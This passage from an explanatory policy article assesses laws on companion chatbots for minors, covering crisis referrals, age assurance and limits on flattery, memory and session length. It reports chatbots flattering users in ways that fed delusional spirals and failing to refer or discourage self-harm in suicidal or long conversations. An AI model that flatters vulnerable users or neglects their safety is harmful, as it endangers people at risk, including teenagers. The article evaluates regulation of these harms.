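A referral helps only if the user follows it, and none of the studies described so far measured how often that happens. SB 243's annual reports won't measure it either, because they will count the referrals a company issued, not the people who got help. If OpenAI's figure is right, Adam Raine's conversations alone would have added more than 100 to such a count. A high number could mean that the safeguard is working well or that it is failing repeatedly with the same people.

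Still, requiring referrals should help where chatbots don't make them. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, which came mostly from a few users and an old model, the chatbot often failed to make a referral after a suicidal message. An unnecessary referral also does little harm. With the direct connection to a crisis line in Adam's Law, a child no longer has to leave the conversation, find a phone and dial. An experiment could easily test whether this leads to more calls by showing half of users a number and the other half a button.

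### Does age assurance work?

Companies can roughly tell who is a child, but the errors are concentrated at the ages that matter most. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from a photograph in 2024, even the best was off by about three years on average. That is accurate enough to tell a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old, but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Most of the teenagers in the lawsuits were 14 to 16.

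A company can catch more teenagers by requiring people to look well over 18, for example 21 or older, but many 18- to 20-year-olds must then prove their age in some other way. Any cutoff will let some teenagers through or wrongly flag some adults. Determined teenagers can also borrow an adult's phone or disguise their location, as the rise in VPN use in Britain suggests some people did.

The second question is whether keeping children away from companion chatbots makes them safer, and there is almost no evidence on this. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors in November 2025 created something like a natural experiment. Researchers could compare its former teenage users with similar teenagers who had used other apps, and see whether the first group became less lonely or moved to a service with fewer rules. The question is more pressing now because excluding minors is the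 cheapest way for a company to comply with California's law.

### Do limits on flattery, memory and time work?

Limits on flattery have the best theoretical support of all these duties, because even occasional flattery made delusional spirals more common in the simulation. GPT-5.4's improvement on GPT-4o showed that companies can reduce the problem.

A law against flattery may not achieve this, because somebody has to decide which replies break it. Even with written definitions and examples for each behaviour, the three members of Moore's team who checked the labels agreed only moderately well with one another. California's and New York's laws don't define flattery. A state could more easily enforce a law that required companies to measure the flattery rate on an agreed set of conversations and publish it. Adam's Law comes close to this because a risk assessment must summarise test results,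 but the company chooses the tests and doesn't have to publish the assessment.

These limits also protect only some of the people who need them. Brooks, Eugene Torres and Stein-Erik Soelberg were all adults, so California's and New York's limits on flattery would have applied to them only if the company had chosen not to check users' ages.

The limits on memory and session length get less attention than the rest of Adam's Law, but they fit the research fairly well. Even newer models failed more often to discourage self-harm when a long history preceded the conversation. Mehta and colleagues found that the chatbot's own earlier messages were the strongest influence on what it wrote next. Short sessions with no memory of earlier ones regularly clear those messages. Microsoft's five-turn limit on Bing in February 2023 did much the same, though the company made other changes too.

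For users aged 16 and 17, however, the law doesn't count reopening a stored conversation as memory, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. A 16-year-old, as Adam Raine was, could therefore return to the same long conversation every evening, an hour at a time, with the chatbot's earlier replies still in its context window.
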